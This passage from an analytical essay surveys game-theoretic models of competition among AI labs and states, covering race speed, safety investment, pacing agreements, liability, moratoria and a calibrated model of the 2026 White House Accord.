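Splitting a fixed pool among more labs also raises the risk in this extension. If spending the whole pool on speed would bring AGI at a rate eight times the discount rate, the risk is 22 percent when two labs share the pool and 28 percent when eight do.

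One of the three researchers had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), risk is highest with two rivals, and adding more makes everyone more careful. If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and the contest sensitivity is 3, the formula gives a risk of 6.7 percent with two rivals and 4.5 percent with five. At a sensitivity of 30, the figures are 42 and 32 percent. These figures are for the safest equilibrium in each case, and there is always another equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible.

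The direction changes because the models differ on who can cause the disaster. In Polborn's model, the least careful player determines the risk, whether or not it wins. A player in a large field is unlikely to win, so it gains little by loosening its restrictions, but it would still die in the catastrophe. In the minimal race, a lab's carelessness matters only if the lab wins, so extra rivals reduce both the expected harm and the expected benefit of carelessness. A regulator who wants to know whether more labs mean more risk should therefore ask whether a losing lab could still cause a catastrophe. Safety tests on the models of second-tier labs could provide some evidence.

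### Mergers, compute limits, commitments and a public project

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, mergers that leave total resources unchanged lead firms to put less into speed, on either side of the critical number. The regulator doesn't need to know that number, but does need to believe that the danger comes mainly from the winner and to accept whatever consumers lose from weaker competition.

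Limits on compute are harder to judge. They always delay AGI, but they make it safer only above the critical number of firms. Below that number they make it more dangerous, because firms cut safety to preserve their speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the remaining ones so that they can invest in both safety and new capabilities. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of scarcer compute depends instead on θ, which is unrelated to the number of firms. A regulator who trusts both models needs to know both θ and whether the number of firms is above the critical number, and the two models may still imply conflicting policies.

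A regulator cannot look up the critical number. In the extended minimal race it is 2 + 1/d, so it depends on how managers compare a disaster with victory. Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top four AI companies. With four labs, the industry is above the critical number if a disaster costs each lab more than half of what winning would bring. That condition seems easy to meet for managers who take human extinction seriously. But the formula comes from one illustration, and other reasonable functions for speed and risk would change the number. It is also not obvious that only four labs should be counted.

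A firm can also try to slow its rivals by slowing down itself. UChicago Harris reports that if one company credibly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In the original two-lab minimal race, each lab normally spends 33 percent of its budget on speed. If one lab can commit in advance, its best choice is 28 percent, and the other then chooses 32 percent. The risk falls from 33 to 30 percent. The committed lab's payoff rises only from 0.333 to 0.337, while its rival's rises to 0.362, so each lab would rather the other committed. If the rival doubts the commitment and doesn't respond, the committed lab ends up slightly worse off than before.

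Outsiders can at least partly observe whether a commitment is credible. A regulator could check how much compute a lab uses for capability research, which could help make the lab's commitment more credible than a promise alone.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to UChicago Harris, it would offer a safer route to innovation and encourage private competitors to be more careful, and Switzerland is pursuing something similar. In the extended minimal race, private labs become more careful only above the critical number. With plentiful resources, d = 1 and two private labs, adding a perfectly safe public project with a speed of 0.1 raises the share each lab spends on speed from 20 to 21 percent. With five labs, the share falls from 28.6 to 28.2 percent. The overall risk falls in both cases, to 17 percent with two labs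 and 26 percent with five, mainly because the public project sometimes wins. A public project that is too slow to win would help little, and a government that funds one would have to keep it cautious even when it falls behind.

### Why labs might ask for rules

Some AI company leaders warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions in development. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such calls need not be purely public-spirited. A firm may want rules because they also bind its rivals, which reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

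Events in September 2026 fit this reading. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on one lab's appeal for outside restraint. A few days later, Amodei called for pacing, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours. Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both companies were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong commercial reason not to slow down alone.

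Labs have reason to ask for common limits whether or not the industry has passed the critical number, so these appeals are not evidence that labs now expect to lose from AGI. In the two-lab minimal race, both labs expect to gain from racing, yet both would be better off if a rule held them to a lower speed. A regulator therefore cannot use the appeals to decide whether restricting compute would make AGI safer or more dangerous.

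## When a shared catastrophe restrains rivals and when it does not

A lab that would slow down under a common rule may still race without one. A catastrophe that would ruin every competitor gives them all a reason for caution, but two recent models disagree about whether a bad enough threat would restrain them without a rule. In one, rivals deploy just as early however bad the disaster would be. In the other, greater danger favours restraint, and above a certain hazard an all-out race is no longer an equilibrium.

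### How the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, treats the race as a contest to deploy first. Two states are developing AGI, and the game ends when one of them, the leader, deploys it at a cost of I. With probability π the AI is safe and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise both states suffer a ruin that costs each of them D. If the leader keeps the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

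leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

A state would rather lead than follow if the leader's payoff is higher. The ruin term is the same for both, so it cancels, which leaves

V > I/π

Holding back gives a state no protection, since its rival's AI would be just as dangerous, so the size of D does not affect when the states deploy. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

D does affect whether deploying is worthwhile at all. The leader's payoff is above zero only if

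V > [I + (1 − π)D]/π

When the prize lies between these two values, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If I is 10, D is 100 and π is 0.8, each state would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 12.5, but it expects a loss from deploying until the prize reaches 37.5. At a prize of 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20. If D rises to 1,000, the states still deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5, but they need a prize of 262.5 to break even. A worse catastrophe therefore does not delay deployment, and it widens the range of prizes at which states deploy at a loss. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also race at a loss, but only when there are enough of them.

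The comparison between leading and following leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. At a prize of 25, both then get 0, which is better than losing 10. Neither gains by deploying if each is confident that the other will hold off, but if each expects the other to deploy at once, each would rather go first. A single round of this game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both hold off and one in which both rush to deploy and end up worse off.

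Waiting easily breaks down, however. Suppose both states expect the prize to grow past 37.5, above which deploying is worthwhile even if the rival waits. Each then wants to deploy just before the other, and repeating this reasoning moves deployment earlier and earlier, until the prize is only 12.5. The cancellation result thus depends on the states' belief that somebody will eventually deploy. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival will accelerate by default. He contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which describes the choice before a race begins and in which the prospect of a sufficiently harmful disaster makes mutual restraint stable.

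In a nuclear standoff, waiting does protect both sides. If neither strikes first, both survive, so the payoff from waiting is about 0 and has no ruin term to cancel the one in the payoff from striking. With the numbers above, a first strike would become attractive only at a prize of 37.5, and that threshold would rise with D. Tan argues that this logic of deterrence doesn't carry over to a race in which the other side's accident kills you too.

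Each state has more reason to deploy first if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state believes that its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. By its estimate, going first lowers the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 when D is 100. That alone covers the cost of deploying, so the state would go first however small the prize. D affects the decision again, but now the states that fear disaster most have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium and finds it in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

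### Warning shots and liability

In Tan's model, a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not by itself make the competitors more cautious, though some people expect it to. If the accident only raises the states' estimate of D, the threshold for deploying stays the same, and with a saviour premium it falls. The accident would help only if it was severe enough to make governments change the payoffs.

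This result assumes that π stays fixed, but the states would probably revise their estimate of it after an accident. If the probability they assign to their AI being safe falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold I/π doubles from 12.5 to 25. So a warning shot may delay deployment if it convinces the states that an accident is more likely than they had thought, even if learning only that an accident would be more harmful does not.

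One way to change the payoffs is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe AI. Call it K. It appears in the leader's payoff but not in the follower's, so it does not cancel, and the threshold for deploying becomes

[I + (1 − π)K]/π

If K equals D, the threshold in the example rises from 12.5 to 37.5, the point at which deploying breaks even if we leave the liability aside. If K equals 2D, it rises to 62.5, the threshold a planner who counts the ruin of both states would choose. Tan therefore derives 2D as the liability that corrects the race. That liability covers only the ruin of the two competitors, and a planner who also cared about everyone else would set it higher.

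Nobody can collect damages after an extinction, so Tan proposes that developers post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He accepts that no one could afford collateral of 2D and recommends getting as close as is feasible. But in his formula a developer pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, whereas under his proposal a developer forfeits the collateral for any uncertified deployment. A certain loss can deter as well as a larger uncertain one, so in the example, collateral of 40 would have the same effect as a liability of 200. For disasters that society would survive, this may make the idea more practical, at least for companies. For two sovereign states, it is hard to say who would hold the collateral.

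Sharing the prize instead reduces the gain from going first. If the follower receives a share S of a safe prize, the threshold becomes I/[(1 − 2S)π]. At S = 0.4 it rises to the planner's 62.5, and at an equal split neither state has any reason to go first. But the winner may be too powerful for anyone to make it share, a weakness Bova and colleagues acknowledged in their windfall clause.

### A frontier and a safety range

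In Tan's model, a state that waits mostly leaves the decision to its rival. Waiting has more of a purpose in the account of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf. He describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, which extends to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The main task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research extends the range, risk evaluation shows where it ends, and restraint keeps the frontier from passing that limit in the meantime.

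*Cooperating against Catastrophe* presents much the same picture mathematically. Each of two labs chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is a hazard only when the more capable lab is above the threshold, and the hazard may grow with the distance between them. Even if both labs pause, systems that are already too powerful stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

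A disaster ends both labs' profits for good. Until then, each unit of a lab's own progress raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them by a smaller amount, β. The model has no other costs or benefits, so a disaster matters to the labs only because it ends their profits.

The two central strategies are racing and pacing. A racing lab always goes at full speed. A pacing lab's speed depends on where both labs stand. When the labs are level, they go at full speed until they reach the safety threshold, then advance at speed g, as fast as safety does. If they are somewhat above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up. If they are very far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. When one lab is behind, it goes at full speed, while the leader usually slows down or stops to let it catch up. The leader gives up its advantage because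 the rival will slow down too once they are level.

### When pacing holds

Suppose that the hazard is a constant h everywhere above the threshold. Write m for α − β, the rate at which each lab's profits grow if both race (in earlier sections, m stood for contest sensitivity). If both labs pace forever, profits grow at the rate gm without risk. If both race forever, profits grow at the rate m, but a disaster may end them at any time, which reduces expected profits at the rate h. With a discount rate of r, each unit of current profit is then worth

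pacing: 1/(r − gm)

racing: 1/(r − m + h)

Pacing is at least as good if

h ≥ (1 − g)m

If profits would grow by 10 percent a year in a race and safety advances half as fast as a lab at full speed, the labs prefer pacing when the hazard is at least 5 percent a year, whatever the discount rate.

At exactly 5 percent, the labs are indifferent between no risk and a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Few people would be, but the labs are because they count only lost profits. If they gave any weight to the harm to everyone else, they would pace at a lower hazard.

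The 5 percent figure describes a joint preference. It compares two futures in which both labs behave alike, and doesn't by itself tell us what a lab will do when it chooses alone. The conditions for equilibrium are

pacing: h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

racing: h ≤ (1 − g)α

Labs can sustain pacing exactly when they jointly prefer it to racing. A lab can always secure the racing payoff by going at full speed, whatever its rival does, so pacing collapses if racing is worth more. If pacing is worth more, the prospect of setting off a race is enough to keep both labs from speeding up.

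The racing condition comes from a different comparison. Imagine a lab that is slightly ahead, is on the safety threshold, and faces a rival that will never slow down. By moving at speed g for a short time, it avoids the hazard h but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if h is greater than (1 − g)α. If α is 20 percent, β is 10 percent and g is 0.5, there are three regions:

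| Hazard above the threshold | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Yes | No |
| 5% to 10% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10% a year | No | Yes |

In the middle region, both labs would be better off pacing, but they may still race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example in which the leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is small, but a leader that expects its rival to keep racing has no reason to accept it.

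Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, to 2 and 4 percent if g rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This is the reverse of offsetting, because labs that stay within the threshold can grow faster when it rises faster, so they gain less by crossing it. But no one in this model chooses how much to spend on safety, which was the main decision in the earlier models. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, a racing equilibrium can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the labs do.

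Cooperation between labs isn't always safe, either. When α exceeds the sum of the discount rate and the hazard, some equilibria in the middle region give both labs higher payoffs than pacing does, because the labs take turns pushing past the threshold. A regulator who sees two labs coordinating their pace would still have to check where the threshold is.

Agreeing on where the threshold lies may be the hardest part in practice. In the model, every lab knows exactly where it is. In Carlsmith's picture, each developer has its own safety range and has to estimate where it ends, and one developer may be careful while another is not. A lab that honestly believes its methods are safe for the next step will look to a more pessimistic rival as if it has broken the pace.

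### What hidden capabilities change

So far, each lab sees its rival's capability immediately, but real labs use their best models internally before releasing them. To represent this, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Until it is deployed, a capability is hidden from the rival and brings no profit or risk. A lab that breaks the pace can therefore race unseen for the length of the lag. It keeps its lead even after the rival finds out and starts racing too, so a longer lag makes cheating more attractive.

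In the middle region, pacing therefore survives only up to some maximum lag. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15 percent, the formulas give these limits:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% a year | About 1 year |
| 6% a year | About 2 years |
| 7% a year | Nearly 5 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

In this example, a delay of a few months between internal use and release would undermine pacing only if the hazard was barely above 5 percent. Below 5 percent, pacing would fail however open the labs were. The numbers are invented, but transparency seems to matter most when the labs are close to indifferent about pacing.

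Labs may therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress early. They could let outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, follow their internal work, which would shorten the lag. In the 2013 race model, where labs chose only once, such openness could raise the risk.

Openness can also backfire when labs do respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop but never restart, and a hazard that comes only from advancing the frontier. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If news of a stop takes long enough to arrive, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In the paper's example, the delay would have to be more than fifteen periods, while a race would last one period on average before disaster struck.

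Doubt about the rival does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm might face an opponent that will never stop. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a reasonable rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. In one example, a firm believes there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. As news gets faster, the equilibrium in which both firms immediately stop disappears, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only once news travels about four times as fast as at that point.

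Monitoring has a further weakness in Tan's winner-takes-all race. While both states are far from deploying, seeing each other's progress reassures them, and each can be careful. Near the end, the state that is behind can see that it is about to lose, which may prompt it to deploy something unsafe before its rival is ready. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

### Two countries and a moratorium

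Critics of a ban on superintelligence often argue that no state would have an interest in complying. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a model adapted from the 2013 race. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses can still win, and because it takes every precaution, its AI is then certain to be safe. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

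A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. W is another name for enmity. The important change from the 2013 model is that C can be any size, so a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat.

Racing instead of pausing adds 0.15 to a state's performance, and the chance of winning depends on the lead divided by σ, which stands for technological uncertainty and is the inverse of contest sensitivity. If the two states are equally capable, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses when

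C ≥ W(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))/0.3 − 1

and the best response to a rival that races when

C ≥ 0.85W(exp(0.15/σ) − 1)/0.3 − 1

Below the lower value, both states race. Above the higher one, both pause. In between, each state does whatever it expects the other to do. For the three settings that Roussel and colleagues plot, the formulas give the following values of C, measured in multiples of what a safe win is worth:

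| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both race below | Both pause above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, a moratorium can be in their interest even without enforcement. Uncertainty about who will win helps a good deal, as it did in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, and so does a smaller advantage for the winner.

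When one state is ahead, it may hold back while its rival cuts corners to try to overtake it. Suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the lead is 0.2. The leader holds back once C exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard holds back only if C exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, only the laggard races, and the risk of catastrophe is about 6 percent.

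Much of this depends on the assumption that a pause removes all the risk. If pausing slowed the states just as much but only cut the risk from 15 to 10 percent, two equal states in the first row of the table would need C to be at least 6, instead of 1.6, to settle on a mutual pause. A moratorium is much easier to justify by self-interest if the states know how to use the time to reduce risk.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more likely because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the founding of government safety institutes. This evidence of concern does not show how governments weigh a catastrophe against victory, which the model's conclusion depends on. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published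 a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Whether restraint lowers the risk or only changes who causes it

These models disagree because they make different assumptions about how one player's holding back affects the total risk. In Tan's race, the total risk stays the same because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system. Restraint only changes who collects the prize if all goes well, so the disaster cancels out of each player's decision.

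In the moratorium model, pausing lowers the risk, but most of the reduction comes when the last state pauses. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equal states that both race face a 15 percent risk. If one pauses, the risk falls only to about 12 percent, because the other will probably win. If both pause, it falls to zero. A state's willingness to pause therefore depends heavily on whether it expects the other to pause too.

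*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also distinguishes leaders from laggards. Only the more capable lab's position creates the hazard, so a leader reduces it by slowing down, at least until its rival overtakes it, but a laggard does not.

People who want their country to race usually assume that restraint achieves nothing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) model this view as a prisoner's dilemma where racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. They think these payoffs understate the dangers of racing and overstate the power the winner would gain. They concede that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but find such certainty implausible, partly because a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race.

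In a later essay, Carlsmith gives an example with different incentives. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does and 10 percent if neither rushes. If your rival is going to rush, you have good reason to rush too. If it isn't, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may well not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperation is stable as long as each side expects it from the other. The belief that the other side will inevitably race can be enough to cause the race. Carlsmith warns that the example fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, since that side will rush whatever the other does.

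He distinguishes two ways a developer can hold back alone. A developer with a lead can "burn" it by spending the time on safety without falling behind, while one without a lead can only drop out, and the remaining competitors then carry on with the same risk. A lab that is well ahead is therefore closer to the pacing scenario, and a lab with rivals close behind or level with it is closer to Tan's.

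The number of competitors matters for the same reason. Suppose two leading labs slow to half speed, and a third developer, one year of full-speed progress behind them, stays at full speed. It catches up after two years. From then on, the frontier moves at the third developer's speed, and the leaders' restraint no longer lowers the hazard. Before relying on a pacing agreement, a government would want to know how far behind the best developer outside the agreement is, because that gap limits how much the agreement can delay progress at the frontier.

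## A calibrated race and the White House Accord

In the models of shared catastrophe, rivals hold back once the hazard is high enough, but the example hazards are invented. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses numbers from a published scenario to estimate how much faster labs develop AI than they would under a common rule. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, then applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026.

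The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 for slowing AI development through domestic law. Gan takes his 18-month baseline and 75 percent chance of catastrophe from its worked example with three companies, where catastrophe means an irreversible takeover by AI. In that example, the chance would fall to about 40 percent if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The AI Futures Project gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard AI would be to make safe.

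### From compute to catastrophe

Gan calls those 18 months, from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, the takeoff period. Each of three identical labs chooses only what share of its compute goes to research, and keeps that share for the whole period. Safety gets 5 percent of compute, and the rest serves customers. Each lab's compute doubles every six months, however the lab uses it.

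Capability rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, at a speed of

productivity × √(research share × compute)

Productivity grows tenfold along the way because better AI helps with research. A lab that gives half its compute to research needs about 15 months to reach the halfway mark and only 3 more to finish. Gan places three quarters of the danger in those last 3 months.

Meanwhile, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard:

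hazard = (danger of running the current system + danger per step × speed) × e⁻ˢ

At a 5 percent safety share, a year of research multiplies all later hazard by 0.36. Slowing down gives a lab more safety knowledge by the time it reaches each level of capability, but also makes it spend more months at that level. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge lowers the risk more than the extra months raise it. If safety research taught the labs nothing, delay would only lengthen their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

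At the end of the takeoff, one lab wins a commercial prize. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity per month. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third if all three are level.

If there is no catastrophe, every lab also keeps a business worth B, and the prize, Π, is worth three times as much. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all of them. A lab's payoff is

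e⁻ᴴ × e⁻ʳᵀ × (Πp + B)

H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of all the labs' monthly hazards, and e⁻ᴴ is the chance that no catastrophe occurs. T is the lab's arrival date, p is its chance of winning, and r is the discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month.

### When a lab accepts another month of delay

V is the amount by which H falls if every lab arrives one month later. If V is 1 percent, the one-month delay lowers H by 0.01.

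Under a common rule, a month of delay changes nobody's odds of winning. The labs gain V in safety and lose r because the payoff comes later, so they accept the month if

V ≥ r

Now let each lab decide alone, but award the prize by lottery, so that speed doesn't help. A lab that delays by a month makes only its own system safer. That system carries 1/N of the total hazard, so the lab gains V/N and still loses r. It accepts the month if

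V ≥ Nr

In a race, the lab also gives up some of its chance of winning. If all labs are level, a month's delay costs it κ(N − 1)/N², or about 1.7 percentage points with three labs. It can expect Π/N + B if all goes well. Write π for the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB), which is one half here. As a proportion of what the lab can expect, the loss is then κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts the month if V/N covers both this loss and r. Multiplying by N gives

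V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

| Who decides | Smallest V that justifies a month's delay | With Gan's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All labs together, under a common rule | r | 0.25% |
| Each lab alone, prize by lottery | Nr | 0.75% |
| Each lab alone, in a race | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% |

A racing lab rejects any month of delay that removes less than 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the cutoff under the common rule. In Gan's baseline, V shrinks as labs slow down, so labs with a lower cutoff end up moving more slowly.

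### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan calculates where these rules lead:

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The race row is an input, because Gan chose κ so that racing labs would pick a 50 percent research share. The other rows are the model's results.

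A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt. The labs would spend about 80 times as much compute on safety as on making AI more capable. They would still reach the end of the takeoff in 69 months, but only because compute doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold in that time. It is hard to see who would pay for so many chips while the product barely improved. The 6 percent risk also requires safety research to keep removing 64 percent of the remaining hazard every year for almost six years. In the baseline, researchers learn as much per month from weak systems as from strong ones and never run short of discoveries, so the benefit of such a long delay is probably overstated.

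The version with a 12-month limit is more useful for a government that can bind only its own labs. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. With that much time, a common rule lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent, about 40 percent of the reduction it achieves without a time limit.

The common rule also differs from the one a planner would choose, because it maximises only the labs' combined payoff. That payoff leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefits customers would get from better AI.

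The outcome depends heavily on the number of labs. With κ and the values of the prize and the business unchanged, two racing labs choose an 11 percent research share and run a 53 percent risk. Four labs choose the maximum share of 95 percent, which leaves nothing for customers, and run an 81 percent risk. With each additional lab, every competitor has one more rival to take the prize from and is responsible for a smaller part of the total hazard.

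### One lab slows down

Gan finds that if one lab alone adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent research share, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of this reduction comes from the cautious lab's own system, since Gan's formulas would still give a risk of about 61 percent if the rivals did not respond at all. A lab that cuts its research share to 10 percent does about as well in relative terms, achieving 30 percent of the reduction from a common rule at that level.

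Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expected competitors to slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. In this model, how rivals respond to a small step toward caution depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times B and speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times B, so rivals do neither. A lab that hopes to lead by example would need to know how much its rivals stand to gain from winning, compared with what they would keep anyway.

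### More safety and more speed

A government might require more safety work without limiting speed. Gan models this by raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. Half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest grows with the square root of the safety share, so labs learn only about 1.6 times as fast. If they kept their research share at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But the labs respond by raising their research share to 75 percent, so the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk is 4.1 percent.

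Labs in the model use 75 percent of their compute for research and 25 percent for safety, which leaves none for customers. They lose no revenue by doing this, because in the model they earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. Real labs need revenue from customers, so they might not speed up as much.

Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If labs learned 25 percent more from a month of work, the risk would be 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but labs would raise their research share to 61 percent, bringing the risk to 66 percent. For improvements between 25 and 100 percent, offsetting cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. In the minimal race, it cancelled all of the gain until labs could go no faster.

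If labs learned a quarter less from each month of safety research, the outcome would be much worse. They would race at the 95 percent maximum and run an 89 percent risk.

The AI Futures Project proposes to regulate safety and speed together. It suggests that labs devote at least 70 percent of their compute to external customers and at least 25 percent to safety, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. It assumes that discoveries from the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. If every lab followed this rule, Gan's formulas would give a takeoff of about 28 months and a risk of about 19 percent. The 10-month delay is shorter than the year China is estimated to need to catch up, and the risk is far below the 47 percent that Gan finds when labs can wait up to 12 months but spend only 5 percent on safety. These figures depend on the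 same guesses as the others, but they suggest that a rule can be useful without nearly halting development.

### If every lab published its findings

In Gan's model, open source means that every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable, so all labs advance together. This achieves as much as the common rule without limiting research.

Suppose one lab does enough extra research to bring everyone's arrival forward by a month. Its odds of winning stay the same, since its rivals also arrive a month earlier. But its discovery makes every lab's system more dangerous, so the lab weighs the whole of V against the month gained. It therefore stops where V equals r, as under the common rule.

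In practice, publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. The model doesn't account for foreign rivals reading the findings, or explain why a lab would publish a discovery that could win it the prize. Somebody would have to enforce publication, which may be as hard as enforcing a limit on speed.

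The AI Futures Project would use publication more narrowly. Labs would have to publish the code and results from the compute they set aside for safety, with limited exceptions. A lab that secretly used that compute for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. A regulator would therefore not have to decide which research counts as safety, but the rule would not change the rest of the race.

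### How much is put in by hand

The AI Futures Project's 40 percent figure matters as much in the model as its 75 percent figure. Gan uses it to set the safety yield, which is how much a given amount of safety work lowers the hazard. The project was guessing what would happen if assessors and a government capped each company's risk, but Gan treats the figure as the result of a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff during which compute stops growing. If the guess had been above about 49 percent, labs would not have chosen a 50 percent research share at any contest sensitivity.

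Gan found κ by working backwards. At a 50 percent research share, another month of delay would cut H by 8.3 percent. Impatience and the hazard externality explain why labs would turn down a month worth up to 0.75 percent, and Gan attributes the other 7.5 percent to the contest. But that 7.5 percent also includes any other reason for haste, such as pressure from investors, fear of China or a belief that the danger is small. The calculation also determines only the product of κ and π, so Gan had to assume that the prize is half of the industry's value. Halving κ lowers the research share from 50 to 8 percent and the risk from 75 to 49 percent.

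The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Going from the race to the common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. If Gan first removes the contest by awarding the prize by lottery, the risk falls by 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. If he first makes each lab count all the hazard from its own research, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates is three times as willing to take risks for the prize. The results show that tackling either cause would help greatly, but they don't establish that the contest accounts for nine tenths of the extra risk.

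With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the shares are 69, 20 and 44 percent. Below a risk of about 11.8 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past a 50 percent research share, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent. If lab leaders privately hold similar views about the takeoff, they would hurry even without a prize for being first, and making the prize less important would not slow them much.

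The model also can't reproduce a 50 percent research share if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. Packing the same total danger into fewer months makes each month at a given level more dangerous, so finishing quickly is itself an advantage. In a 9-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals choose 50 percent would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can. This is a serious limitation, because Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median takeoff forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. If he keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, labs in a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race as fast as they can.

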